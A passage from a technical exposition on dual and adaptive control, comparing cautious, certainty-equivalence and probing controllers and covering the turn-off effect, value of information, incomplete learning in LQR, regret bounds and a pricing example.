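The certainty-equivalence controller ignores the second term and makes the first one zero, which gives *u* = 1/*m*. The cautious controller minimises the whole expression. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

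*u* = *m* / (*m*² + *P*)

This is the certainty-equivalent action multiplied by *m*²/(*m*² + *P*), a factor that falls towards zero as uncertainty grows. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2024) derives the same factor for linear systems with several unknown parameters.

A larger turn also gives a sharper measurement of θ. The variance update given earlier for this model simplifies to:

*P′* = *P* / (1 + *Pu*²)

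When *m* = 0.5 and *P* = 1, the technician thinks turning the knob right probably raises the reading, but there is a 31% chance that doing so lowers it.

| Controller | Action | Expected cost | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Cautious | 0.4 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| Certainty equivalence | 2 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

Certainty equivalence has a much higher expected loss than leaving the knob alone, but it removes four-fifths of the variance in the technician's estimate of the parameter. Caution gives the lowest expected loss possible on a single attempt, but the technician learns little from it.

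### How many later decisions the knowledge will serve

A probing controller has no such simple formula, because its best action depends on how often it will use what it learns. The effect of the horizon is easiest to see if the technician learns only from her first attempt. Suppose she then updates her belief to mean *m′* and variance *P′*, and follows the cautious rule on every later attempt. Apart from the noise, each later attempt has an expected loss of *P′*/(*m′*² + *P′*). She does not know *m′* in advance, so she has to average this loss over a Gaussian with mean *m* and variance *P* − *P′*.

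The average later cost is 0.75 per attempt if she starts with the cautious action and 0.39 if she starts with the certainty-equivalent one. The table gives the total cost for each way of choosing the first action. It leaves out the noise, which adds 1 per attempt in every case.

| Later attempts | Best first action | Total with best first action | Total with certainty equivalence first | Total with caution first |
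|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.53 | 4.39 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 38.5 | 43.4 | 75.7 |

Compared with caution, probing lowers the total by only about 1% with one later attempt, about 16% with ten, and about half with a hundred. The best first action grows slowly with the number of later attempts, because the immediate loss rises roughly with the square of the action while the later loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to it. With a hundred later attempts, the best first action is larger than the certainty-equivalent action, which ignores uncertainty about the parameter.

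Certainty equivalence starts to outperform caution at about nine later attempts, even though neither rule takes learning into account. Its first action does worse on that attempt than the cautious one, but it gives more information about the unknown parameter. The comparison favors certainty equivalence in one respect, since all three columns use the cautious rule after the first action. If the later actions were 1/*m′* instead, the expected total would be infinite, because *m′* can be arbitrarily close to zero.

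The entire gain comes from learning about θ. Turning the knob does not change θ, and the technician's estimate after the first attempt is still 0.5 on average. If she already knew θ, *P* would be zero, both formulas would give 1/θ, and probing would only worsen her results.

In a more realistic version, every attempt adds to what she knows. *Linear Decision with Experimentation* (MacRae, 1972) prints Prescott's numerically computed first actions for this version, with four decisions and the same noise, target and variance. The gap between the cautious and optimal actions is widest at an estimate of zero, where the cautious controller does nothing and the optimal action is 0.56. At an estimate of 0.4, the cautious action is 0.34 and the optimal action is 0.72. At 1 they are 0.50 and 0.58, and at 3 they are the same to two decimal places. When the estimate is large, the uncertainty is proportionally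 small, so little deliberate probing is needed.

MacRae's own approximate method also does nothing when the estimate is zero. To keep the calculation manageable, the method assumes that future readings will shrink the variance but not change the estimate. Every later action in the plan is therefore also zero, so acting now to reduce the variance has no benefit. She considered the method reasonable when the standard deviation is less than about 1.5 times the estimate.

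### When a longer horizon calls for a smaller action

The knob problem oversimplifies the effect of the horizon, because a miss on one attempt doesn't carry over to the next. In many systems the state does carry over, and the controller can postpone part of the work until it knows more.

MacRae studied such a system. At each step the state keeps 70% of its value, a constant pushes it up by 3.5, and the controller tries to hold it at zero with an input of unknown strength. The estimated strength is −0.5, with a variance of 0.5, and there is no penalty on inputs. With a horizon of four periods, the first input is 7.0 under certainty equivalence, 4.0 under the cautious controller, and 3.1 under MacRae's method, which accounts for learning, unlike the other two. With a horizon of sixteen periods, the cautious controller's first input rises to 4.4, while the first input under her method is still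 3.1.

The cautious controller chooses its input as if its uncertainty would never shrink, so its calculation includes no benefit from waiting. The learning controller takes into account that even a modest input will provide some information about how strongly inputs act. It therefore does less at first and makes up for it later, when acting is less risky. MacRae found this pattern only when the initial uncertainty was moderate. With a variance of 2, her method started with an input of 1.9 and the cautious controller with 1.6, so some deliberate experimenting was worthwhile.

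Allowing for future learning therefore gives the controller a reason to make its first action stronger, in order to learn, and a reason to make it weaker, because it will be able to act better later. Only the first reason applies in the knob problem.

### How caution turns itself off

Åström's "turn-off effect" is severe enough that Wittenmark (1971) devoted a report to it, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. The knob problem shows how it happens.

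Suppose the estimate is 0.1 and the variance is still 1. Certainty equivalence would turn the knob by 10, while caution turns it by 0.099 and removes only about 1% of the variance. More generally, when *m*² is much smaller than *P*, the cautious action is close to *m*/*P*, and it removes about *m*² of variance. The variance of the next estimate equals the variance that the reading removes, so the next estimate is roughly:

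*m′* = *m*(1 + *Z*)

where *Z* is a standard Gaussian draw. The multiplier 1 + *Z* averages exactly 1, as the martingale property requires, but its typical size (the geometric mean) is only 0.81. In most runs that start this way, the estimate therefore shrinks, the next action shrinks with it, and the next reading is less informative still. The total variance removed is roughly the sum of the squares of these shrinking estimates. That sum is finite, so the controller can stop learning for good with *P* still close to 1. In the other runs, a large reading pushes the estimate away from zero and learning starts again.

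The effect is worse if θ drifts over time. Each step of drift adds variance, and if it adds more than the *m*² the controller removes, the controller's uncertainty grows and its actions shrink further. Ritschel concludes that cautious control suits systems with constant or nearly constant parameters but not, in general, systems whose parameters vary.

Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, compares the three controllers on an integrator with an unknown gain, a system that multiplies each input by the gain and adds the result to its current output. The controllers behave alike when the estimate of the gain is accurate. If the estimate is poor and the output is moderately far from its target, the optimal controller takes larger actions than either of the others. If the output is very far from its target, the optimal controller acts much like the cautious one. One likely reason is that a large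 error calls for a large correction anyway, so even a cautious action is informative.

He also simulated a gain that varied tenfold and changed sign halfway through. The dual controller handled this with little difficulty, switching between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero, where a cautious controller is most likely to turn off.

### Cheaper ways to probe

The optimal controller can rarely be computed, so engineers usually improve the cautious one instead. Ritschel describes several ways to do this, and the example with *m* = 0.5 and *P* = 1 shows how they differ.

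The simplest remedy is to set a minimum size for the input. If the minimum is 1, the controller raises its cautious action of 0.4 to 1 and leaves larger cautious actions unchanged. This produces some data when turn-off happens, but it does not remove the cause.

Another approach limits the uncertainty instead. The controller might have to cut the variance by at least half at each step, which in the example again means an action of at least 1. In one version that Ritschel gives, the controller must make a proportional cut only while the variance exceeds the square of the estimate. Once the estimate is accurate enough, the variance only has to stay below a fixed fraction of that square. The controller therefore probes hard at first and much less later.

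A designer can also reward information in the cost function. Simply adding a penalty for the variance that will remain can create several local minima, so the controller has to search for the best action numerically. A different reward, based on the ratio of the old variance to the new one, gives an explicit formula. For the knob problem it is:

*u* = *m* / (*m*² − ρ*P*)

The designer chooses ρ. Setting it to −1 gives caution, 0 gives certainty equivalence, and a positive value gives a larger action than either. The formula fails when ρ reaches *m*²/*P*, or 0.25 in the example, because the reward for information then outweighs the penalty for missing the target and the best action is infinite.

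The right value of ρ depends on the horizon. To reproduce the best first actions in the table above, the designer would need a ρ of about −0.7 for one later attempt, −0.14 for ten and 0.09 for a hundred. A minimum input or a variance limit has the same weakness. All these methods make the controller experiment without calculating how much an experiment is worth.

The designer can also leave the cautious controller unchanged and add a separate test signal, such as one that switches pseudo-randomly between two values. The signal can run all the time or only at chosen moments. Random inputs can also be part of an optimal controller. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) solves a worst-case problem exactly for a class of systems in which even the sign of the input's effect is unknown. The optimal controller computes a score for how well the data support the best-fitting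 model. If the score is high enough relative to the size of the state, the controller acts as if that model were true. Otherwise it adds a random component to its input.

A more computationally demanding approach estimates the value of the experiment itself. Bar-Shalom (1985), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, reprints such a method, which he developed with Carl Wenk for a system known to match one of a few candidate models. For each possible action, the controller predicts how confident it will be in each model after the next reading. It then estimates how much acting on the wrong model would worsen future control.

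In one example with two candidate models, an action of 4.3 left too much doubt about which model was correct, and the method calculated a cost of 2,090 for using the wrong model's controller. Raising the action to 4.9 cut that figure to 182 and the total expected cost from 127 to 70. Somewhat beyond 4.9, increasing the action added more cost than the extra information saved.

### What happened in simulations

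Researchers can't derive which approximation is best from formulas, so they compared the controllers by Monte Carlo simulation, running each one many times with random noise and random true parameters. Bar-Shalom and Tse used a system whose only unknown parameter was the strength of its input. The controller made two decisions and could see the state exactly. They averaged 10,000 runs for each first action they tried, which also let them find the optimal first action by search.

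| Case | Main feature | Certainty equivalence | Caution | Their probing controller | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Inputs are expensive | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.35 | 17.23 |
| II | Inputs are cheap | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.65 | 12.50 |
| III | As II, with more noise | 18.47 | 14.55 | 15.07 | 14.54 |
| IV | As II, with an estimated strength of zero | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| V | Smaller constant push on the state | 2.11 | 1.89 | 1.93 | 1.88 |
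| VI | As V, with a state that fades faster | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| VII | The first result carries no cost | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Probing made a large difference only in Case IV, where the cautious and certainty-equivalence controllers both started with an input of zero. They learned nothing from it, and each had an average cost of 24.10. The probing controller started with an input of 2.40 and had an average cost of 18.70. The optimal first input was smaller, at 1.67, and gave a cost of 17.60. Two other learning methods, MacRae's and one by the economist Gregory Chow, also started with zero and did no better than the cautious controller.

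In the other six cases, the probing controller did slightly worse than the cautious one. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute the cautious controller's good performance to the short horizon, which left only one later decision to benefit from an experiment. The cautious controller also had to act to offset a constant push on the state, and this accidentally taught it about the input's strength. It did not learn this way when its estimate of that strength was zero.

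The optimal first action was smaller than the cautious one in Case I (1.63 against 1.71) and Case II (2.46 against 2.69), so MacRae's finding isn't just a product of her approximation. In Case VII, where the first result didn't count and experimenting carried little penalty, the optimal first action was larger than the cautious one (0.85 against 0.49). The probing controller's first action in that case was far too small, at 0.08.

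*First Order Dual Control* (Norman, 1976) tested a longer horizon of ten decisions, with 100 runs for each setting. The controllers had to hold the state near zero for nine periods and then bring it to a final target. When that target was also zero, caution did slightly better than probing, with an average cost of 9.7 against 10.5. When the target was 1,000, hitting it required an accurate estimate of the input's strength, and the average cost was about 162,000 for certainty equivalence, 84,000 for caution and 6,000 for probing. A controller that knew the true parameters averaged about 4,900, so probing removed nearly all of the extra cost of not knowing them.

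Norman also found a setting in which probing clearly did worse than caution. He made the state persist from one period to the next, gave the input ten times its earlier strength, and set a final target of 10. Over 300 runs, the average cost was 15.9 for caution and 20.5 for probing. Probing did badly when the initial estimate of the input's strength was close to zero. Poor knowledge gives a probing controller a reason to experiment, but also makes its estimate of the experiment's cost unreliable. In one run the estimated strength was 0.157 and the true value was 1. The probing controller chose an input of −8.1, expecting a small effect, and pushed the state to −8.4. It had to use the next period to correct this, and its total cost was 47.7, compared with 12.4 for caution.

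The method that Bar-Shalom developed with Wenk did better. In 200 runs of one example, its average cost was 33% lower than that of certainty equivalence. In another example, its cost was half that of a controller that averaged the best actions for each candidate model. From his experience with such problems, Bar-Shalom expected probing to help most when the final result matters a great deal and the run is too short for the controller to learn enough by accident. Norman's results fit the first condition. The second shows why the number of later decisions is an incomplete guide to the value of probing, since a longer run gives the controller more chances to use what it learns but also more time to learn it without probing.

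### When information has no effect on future cost

The simulations show that the incentive to probe can be large, small or absent in systems that look much alike. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson give an exact condition for its absence in the model *y* = θ*u* + noise. They consider one decision at a time and write the cost-to-go after it as a function *J*(*m*, *P*) of the new belief. The full-information value φ(θ) is what *J* becomes when the controller knows θ exactly. For functions that are smooth and do not grow too fast, they prove that the information from an action has no effect on the expected future cost exactly when:

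*J*(*m*, *P*) = average of φ(θ) over θ ~ N(*m*, *P*)

Suppose *J* is always the average of φ over the current belief. After an observation, *J* is the average over the new belief. Averaging this over everything the controller might observe gives the average over the old belief, so the observation doesn't change the expected value of *J*. Conversely, suppose no observation changes the expected value of *J*. This must hold even for an observation so sharp that it almost reveals θ. The expected value of *J* after such an observation is close to the average of φ over the old belief, so the present value of *J* must equal that average.

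There is also a test that does not require computing the average. An observation that removes a small amount of variance η does two things. It lowers *P*, which changes *J* by −η times ∂*J*/∂*P*. It also moves the estimate randomly up or down, which changes *J* on average by η times half of its curvature in *m*. The two effects cancel when:

∂*J*/∂*P* = ½ ∂²*J*/∂*m*²

This is the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a rod, with the variance *P* in place of time and φ in place of the initial temperatures. As *P* grows, *J* becomes an increasingly blurred version of φ. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson call the left side minus the right side the "source". It is the expected reduction in *J* per unit of variance removed by a very small observation, so information helps when the source is positive and harms when it is negative.

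For a single later attempt by the cautious rule in the knob problem, *J* is *P*/(*m*² + *P*), and the source works out as:

(*m*² − *P*)² / (*m*² + *P*)³

This is never negative. At *m* = 0.5 and *P* = 1 it is 0.29, so removing a hundredth of the variance would save about 0.003 on the next attempt. It is zero when *P* equals *m*², because the cautious action peaks there as a function of the estimate, and a slightly different estimate leads to almost the same action. Information that does not change the action has no value, although an observation that moves the estimate further could still change it.

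Any cost-to-go is the average of φ(θ) plus a remainder. The average is the expected cost if the controller were going to learn θ without having to explore, so the remainder is the cost of not knowing θ. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson show that the incentive to explore comes entirely from this remainder. If it is zero, the controller should take the action that is best for the current step. In their model that is the certainty-equivalent action, because they assume a current cost that certainty equivalence minimises. In the knob problem it would be the cautious action. Their result covers only one step of the calculation and does not establish that certainty equivalence is optimal over a whole run.

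One such neutral function is *m*² + *P*, the expected value of θ². Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson show that, with any number of unknown parameters, an observation does not change the expected value of the sum of the squared estimates and the variances, whatever the input. They use this to prove that the Bellman equation has a unique solution in a version of the problem where inputs and costs are unbounded and the noise takes only countably many values. Earlier proofs of this kind, by Nicholas Kiefer, Yaw Nyarko and others, required bounded inputs and costs.

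### Information that does harm

Changing the weight on the variance in this neutral function creates an incentive in one direction or the other. Take *J* = *m*² + λ*P*, for which the source is λ − 1. Suppose the controller's current task is to match its input to θ, at a cost of (*u* − θ)², so that certainty equivalence plays *m*. With *m* = 0.5 and *P* = 1, the best action is the one that minimises:

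(*u* − 0.5)² + (λ − 1) / (1 + *u*²)

If λ is 1, the second term disappears and the best action is 0.5. If λ is 2, remaining uncertainty is heavily penalized and the best action rises to 0.8. If λ is 0.5, the best action falls to 0.36, because the controller accepts a worse result now to learn less.

A controller that will keep optimising the same objective never has a reason to avoid free information, since the information cannot raise its expected cost. A free reading can raise the expected cost only if someone will use it in a way that is worse, by the present objective, than ignoring it.

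It is possible to say what sort of later behaviour would produce the harmful cases. Suppose a later decision-maker has the same task of matching θ but plays *k* times the estimate. The expected cost is then:

(*k* − 1)²*m*² + *P*

Each unit of variance removed lowers the expected cost by 1 − (*k* − 1)². With *k* = 1, the decision-maker uses the estimate correctly, and the reduction is one unit. With *k* = 2, it overreacts so much that better information doesn't change the expected cost. With *k* = 3, each unit of variance removed raises the expected cost by 3, because better information makes the estimate vary more and the decision-maker overreacts to every change. A *k* of about 2.22 gives the same incentive to avoid information as λ = 0.5.

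Information can harm the present controller even when the later decision-maker is competent. With *k* = −1, the later decision-maker plays the opposite of the estimate, as a successor with opposed aims might, and each unit of variance removed again adds 3 to the present controller's loss. The present controller would then do well to keep its successor from learning the parameter, much as an agent whose objective depends on the answers it gets may avoid asking.

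## Regulators and sellers that settle on a wrong model

*Incomplete learning* means settling permanently on a wrong estimate because the chosen actions no longer produce data that would correct it. The cautious controller that turns itself off is one example, since it stops learning when it stops acting. But a controller that acts strongly at every step can also stop learning if it always follows the same rule.

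### A false model that fits the data

Linear-quadratic regulation (LQR) is the LQG problem with a perfect sensor. In the adaptive version, the controller sees the state *x* exactly but does not know the constants *a* and *b* that govern it:

*x′* = *ax* + *bu* + noise

Let the noise have variance 1 and let each step cost 0.44*x*² + *u*². The controller uses the feedback rule *u* = −*kx*, so the state follows:

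*x′* = (*a* − *bk*)*x* + noise

The data now depend on *a* and *b* only through *a* − *bk*. A longer run improves the estimate of *a* − *bk* but never determines *a* and *b* separately. Control theorists call this *closed-loop identification*, because the controller identifies only the combined behaviour of the system and its own feedback.

Suppose the controller's estimate of (*a*, *b*) is (0.9, 1), the constants from the LQG example. The best *k* for these values is 0.4, and the controller predicts that the state will keep half its value at each step. The true system is (0.7, 0.5), but with *k* = 0.4 its state also keeps half its value, because 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The state's variance, 1/(1 − 0.5²) = 1.33, and the cost per step, (0.44 + 0.4²) × 1.33 = 0.80, therefore both match the controller's predictions. The best rule for the true system is *k* = 0.22, with a cost of 0.75 per step.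 The controller's cost stays 0.051 per step above this minimum for ever, because nothing it observes gives it a reason to change *k*.

Many other systems would produce the same data under *k* = 0.4:

| True (*a*, *b*) | Best *k* | Lowest possible cost | Cost with *k* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (1.3, 2) | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| (0.7, 0.5) | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
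| (0.1, −1) | −0.03 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the last row the controller pushes in the wrong direction and nearly doubles its cost, yet its data still fit its model perfectly.

A controller gets stuck only if its model fits the data and the rule that produced the data is optimal under that model. For the true system (0.7, 0.5), there is one such model for every *k* in a wide range. With *k* = 0.6, the model is about (1.35, 1.58) and the control cost is 0.95. With *k* = 0, the model is (0.7, 0) and the control cost is 0.86. Inputs have no effect in this second model, so the controller never acts. In the plane of possible estimates, these models form a curve that passes through the true system.

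Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018), in *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, call such estimates unfalsifiable and prove that the set of them has measure zero, so an estimate drawn at random would almost never be one. But a certainty-equivalence controller does not draw its estimates at random. If its estimate is off the curve, the data contradict it and pull it towards the curve. Once the estimate is on the curve, only the small, incidental changes in *k* that the controller made on the way can move it along the curve, and these fade as the estimate settles.

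### Reaching the right rule with the wrong parameters

The trap depends on the cost function. If that function penalizes only the variance of the output, and not the inputs, the best rule cancels the predictable part of the next output completely, so *k* = *a*/*b*. A controller with the estimate (0.9, 1) would then use *k* = 0.9 and expect successive outputs to be unrelated. On the true system (0.7, 0.5), each output would keep a quarter of the last one, since 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.25, and the controller would revise its estimate. Its predictions match the data only when its ratio of *a* to *b* is right. An estimate of (1.4, 1) is wrong in both numbers, but its ratio is 1.4, as in the true system, so it gives the best possible control.

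In *On Self-Tuning Regulators* (1973), Åström and Wittenmark analysed a self-tuning regulator in this setting. It fits a model by least squares and applies the minimum-variance rule for that model. They proved that if the estimates converge, the resulting rule is the one an engineer would have computed from the true parameters. They found this somewhat surprising, because the least-squares estimate is biased.

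*Self tuning regulators* (1975) discusses a simple case where the bias helps. Suppose the controller knows that *b* = 1, the true *a* is 0.7, and half of each random disturbance carries over into the next step. The last output contains the last disturbance, so the controller can use it to predict the carry-over, and the best *k* is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Least squares cannot distinguish the carry-over from the system's own persistence, so the estimate of *a* settles at 1.2. A controller that knew the true *a* but ignored the carry-over would use *k* = 0.7 and get an output variance of 1.25, compared with 1 for the regulator with the biased estimate.

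The minimum-variance regulator needs no experiments because regulating well produces the data that determine its rule. This no longer holds when the objective also penalizes inputs, as in the LQR example. Among the models that match the data under *k* = 0.4, that rule is optimal only for (0.9, 1), so confirming that it is right requires knowing both parameters.

### Finite sets of models

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, showed that the trap also occurs outside linear systems. They studied a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend on the action and on an unknown parameter from a finite list. Each parameter value comes with a fixed control rule. At every step, the controller finds the value that makes its past observations most probable and applies the rule for that value. They proved that the estimate converges to a value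 that gives the right probabilities under its own rule but may give the wrong ones under every other rule.

Petr Mandl showed in 1974 that the estimate converges to the truth if the candidate models give distinguishable data whatever the controller does. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this condition is restrictive, since even a choice between two slot machines violates it. Suppose machine A pays out half the time, and machine B either 30% or 70% of the time. A player who thinks B pays out 30% of the time plays A, and A's results give no information about B. If B really pays out 70% of the time, she keeps playing A forever and loses 0.2 payouts per play on average.

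*Optimistic World Models* (2026) describes the same trap in model-based deep reinforcement learning, where an agent fits a model of its environment and chooses the policy that is best according to that model. The agent can settle on a model and policy that are consistent with each other but worse than it could achieve.

### A bias towards low-cost models

Any false model that the controller settles on either overestimates the minimum cost or gets it right. Such a model fits the data under its own best rule, so the true system has the same cost under that rule as the model predicts. The best rule for the true system can only do as well or better. In the table above, the model that the controller settles on has the highest minimum cost of the five.

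P. R. Kumar and A. Becker used this fact in 1982 to design a remedy. Their controller adds a bonus to each model's score, which is larger for models with a lower optimal cost (or a higher optimal reward). It then acts as if the model with the best total score were true. In the LQR example, the lowest-cost model that fits the data under *k* = 0.4 is (0, −1.25), for which the best action is to do nothing. The controller therefore tries *k* = 0 and finds that the state keeps 0.7 of its value at each step, whereas the model predicted that it would keep none. This refutes the model and shows that *a* = 0.7. Combined with the earlier finding that *a* − 0.4*b* = 0.5, it gives *b* = 0.5. The drawback of this optimism is that the controller incurs a cost of 0.86 per step during the trial. If the data had not refuted the model, the controller would have achieved the low cost that the model predicted.

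*Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020) states that the bonus's weight must increase without limit, but more slowly than the number of steps. In the slot machine example, suppose B is the 70% machine but fails to pay on its first three plays. These failures favour the 30% model by 2.54 in log-likelihood, while the 70% model offers 0.2 more reward per play. The player returns to B once the weight exceeds 2.54/0.2, or 12.7. With a fixed weight of 10, she would never return. She would return after about 160 plays if the weight equalled the square root of the number of plays, but only after more than 300,000 if it equalled the natural logarithm of that number.

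The weight must grow more slowly than the number of plays. Otherwise, the player would keep returning to B even if it really paid 30%. With the square-root weight, she would play such a B about 60 times in the first 10,000 plays, losing about 12 payouts. *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (2019) lists later papers proving that the method reaches the best long-run average in various settings, including LQG control.

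The biased controller still selects its actions by pure certainty equivalence, acting as if one model were true and never computing the value of an observation. The way it chooses that model leads it to experiment, so it is in effect a probing controller.

### Persistent excitation

Another remedy is to vary the inputs enough to separate the parameters. In the one-state system, the data are *persistently exciting* if the average square of α*x* + β*u* stays above some fixed positive number for every choice of weights with α² + β² = 1. A fixed rule *u* = −*kx* fails this test because *kx* + *u* is always zero, however large the state and input are.

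Adding a small random push *e* with variance *s*² to the control fixes this. Then *u* = −*kx* + *e*, so *kx* + *u* equals *e*, which varies. After *n* steps, the standard error of the estimate of *b* is about 1/(*s*√*n*).

The push also adds about 1.2*s*² to the cost of each step in the example. A standard error of 0.1 requires *ns*² = 100, which adds about 120 units of cost in total, whether the controller pushes hard for a short time or gently for a long time. That accuracy is enough to distinguish 0.5 from 1 and remove nearly all of the loss of 0.051 per step, so the savings exceed the added cost within about 2,500 steps.

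The excitation can also come from the task. Kumar and Praly (1987) studied self-tuning controllers that make an output follow a reference signal. These controllers achieve the smallest possible average squared tracking error however little the reference signal varies, and their parameter estimates also converge to the true values if it varies enough. Models with more parameters require a more varied signal. A heating controller, for instance, may learn more about a house if the residents change the set temperature often.

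Excitation also protects adaptive controllers against disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that engineers in the 1980s obtained this robustness either by using persistently exciting command signals or by modifying the adaptation rule. For a linear system, Rantzer's *Dual Control Revisited* gives a guaranteed tolerance of modelling errors that is proportional to a measured level of excitation. His controller adds an exploration term to its ordinary feedback, in the direction in which past inputs have varied least once the effect of the state is removed. The term is proportional to the size of the state, so it vanishes as the state settles at zero.

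### How little probing is enough in LQR

Constant probing is wasteful once the estimates are good. Researchers measure the waste by *regret*, the total extra cost compared with a controller that knew the parameters from the start. A controller stuck on a false model has regret proportional to the number of steps *T*.

In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved that the extra cost per step from using certainty equivalence with slightly wrong parameters is proportional to the square of the parameter error. Halving the error therefore cuts the extra cost to a quarter. An earlier robust design, which allowed for errors in the model, had a guarantee proportional to the error itself. The robust design tolerates larger errors, while certainty equivalence may fail to stabilise the system until the estimates are fairly good. Once they are,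 certainty equivalence has the better guarantee.

Weak probing is enough because the added cost grows with the square of the error in *b*. In the example, near the best rule, each unit of squared error adds about 0.25 to the cost per step, and each unit of push variance adds about 1.19. The squared error is about 1 divided by the total push variance so far. If the variance at step *t* is *q*/√*t*, the pushes and the remaining error each add a total cost proportional to √*T* over *T* steps. The best *q* is about 0.33, which gives a total regret of about 1.5√*T*. If the variance fell more slowly, the pushes would account for most of the regret, and if it fell faster, the errors would.

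Over 10,000 steps this comes to about 155 units, compared with 508 for the controller stuck on (0.9, 1). Over a million steps it comes to about 1,550, compared with 51,000. But in a run of fewer than about 900 steps, keeping the false model gives a lower total than learning the true one.

Mania and colleagues showed that this kind of added noise gives regret of order √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier analysis, which relied on the robust design's weaker guarantee, reached only *T* to the power 2/3. Faradonbeh and colleagues got nearly the same √*T* rate by adding noise to the parameter estimates instead of the inputs. Their perturbations shrink roughly as *t* to the power −1/4. The controller needs new ones only at the start of each episode, and the episodes get longer over time.

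Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that more sophisticated methods cannot in general improve on √*T*. Their proof takes a system with best rule *k* and considers nearby systems in which *b* is larger by some δ and *a* is larger by δ*k*. These systems produce identical data under *k*, but each has a different best rule. A controller must deviate from *k* to tell them apart, and both the regret this adds and the information it yields are proportional to the squared deviations. If the total regret is *R*, the controller has information of order *R*, so the squared error in its rule is at least of order 1/*R*, and over *T* steps that error adds regret of about *T*/*R*. Since *R* includes this regret, it cannot be much smaller than √*T*.

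With several states and inputs, the best possible regret is proportional to the number of inputs times √(number of states × *T*). Certainty equivalence with added noise achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Simchowitz and Foster warn that undirected noise works unusually well in LQR. In general problems with discrete states and actions, it can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If a reward lies at the end of a long corridor and each wrong step sends the learner back to the start, random steps will almost never reach it.

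Fisher and Annaswamy (2025), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, use a sum of sine waves instead of random noise as the exploratory signal and prove a regret bound comparable to earlier ones. Many earlier methods had to start with a controller that already stabilised the system, or relied on exploration to keep it stable. Fisher and Annaswamy's controller needs neither, but the engineer must know certain bounds on the parameters, and the uncertainty must enter the system through the same channels as the inputs. In their simulations, its regret was similar to that of existing methods when those methods' requirements held and much smaller when they did not.

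### When regret grows only logarithmically

If the controller in the example were given *b* = 0.5, it could estimate *a* from the closed loop without any push. Its squared error in *a* and its extra cost per step would both fall in proportion to 1/*t*. The extra costs would add up to a regret of about half the natural logarithm of *T*, or only about 5 units over 10,000 steps.

Faradonbeh and colleagues found that other kinds of prior knowledge can have the same effect, such as knowing which entries of the system's matrices are zero. They proved that regret then grows at most as the square of the logarithm. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to nonlinear systems that a learner controls in repeated episodes. The learner explores for an initial period and then uses plain certainty equivalence. Its regret grows only as a power of the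 logarithm if the *optimal* policy is persistently exciting, meaning that the data from running it would reveal all the unknown parameters. A nearly optimal policy then produces nearly as good data, so the learner keeps learning as its control improves.

A controller can perform well without learning every parameter. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, finds the exact boundary between regret rates for LQR when the true system lies close to a known one, at a distance that shrinks as *T* to the power −1/4. A change in the system is called invisible if it leaves the data unchanged under the known system's best rule. Logarithmic regret is possible if no invisible change alters the best rule to first order. If some invisible change does, √*T* regret is the best any controller can achieve. If no change at all, visible or invisible, alters the best rule to first order, regret stays bounded.

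Liu gives an example with two states and one input, in which the best rule is *u* = −0.3 times the first state and the second state is pure noise. One invisible change makes the input affect the second state too, and adds an effect of the first state on the second that exactly cancels the input's. The best rule stays the same, so failing to detect this change does no harm. The other invisible change strengthens the input's effect on the first state and raises that state's persistence to compensate. This change alters the best rule and follows the same pattern as the example with (0.9, 1) and (0.7, 0.5).

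Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, extends the analysis to noisy sensors and a fixed set of possible systems. Regret depends on an exponent ρ, at least 1, which measures how quickly the evidence distinguishing two systems vanishes as their best rules become more alike. Regret is logarithmic when ρ is 1 and of order *T* to the power 1 − 1/ρ when ρ is larger, so ρ = 3/2 gives *T* to the power 1/3 and ρ = 2 gives √*T*. An engineer can compute ρ before collecting any data if the description of the possible systems is exact. Liu's controller then applies random pushes whose variance shrinks at a rate suited to ρ.

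Regret proportional to *T* can be unavoidable when some part of the state affects the cost but not the sensor measurements. In Liu's example, the unknown parameter affects only such a hidden state, so no experiment could reveal it. If the cost depends only on measured outputs and inputs, regret need not grow faster than √*T*.

### A seller who stops learning demand

A shop that sets its own prices can settle on a wrong model in the same way. Suppose it believes that daily demand is 20 − 2*p* at price *p*. It then sets a price of 5 to maximize revenue, expecting to sell 10 units and take in 50. The true demand is 15 − *p*, which also gives 10 sales at a price of 5, so the shop's sales match its forecast. But the best price is 7.5, which would bring in 56.25, so the shop forgoes 6.25 a day. As in the LQR example, almost any price *p* is optimal under some false belief that also predicts sales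 correctly at that price. Here, that belief is that demand falls by (15 − *p*)/*p* units for each unit increase in price.

A new shop will probably have tried a few prices before settling, which gives it some evidence about the slope of its demand curve. But as its prices converge, this evidence stops accumulating. Arnoud den Boer and Bert Zwart showed in 2014 that a seller who always charges the price that currently looks best has a positive probability of never converging to the optimal price.

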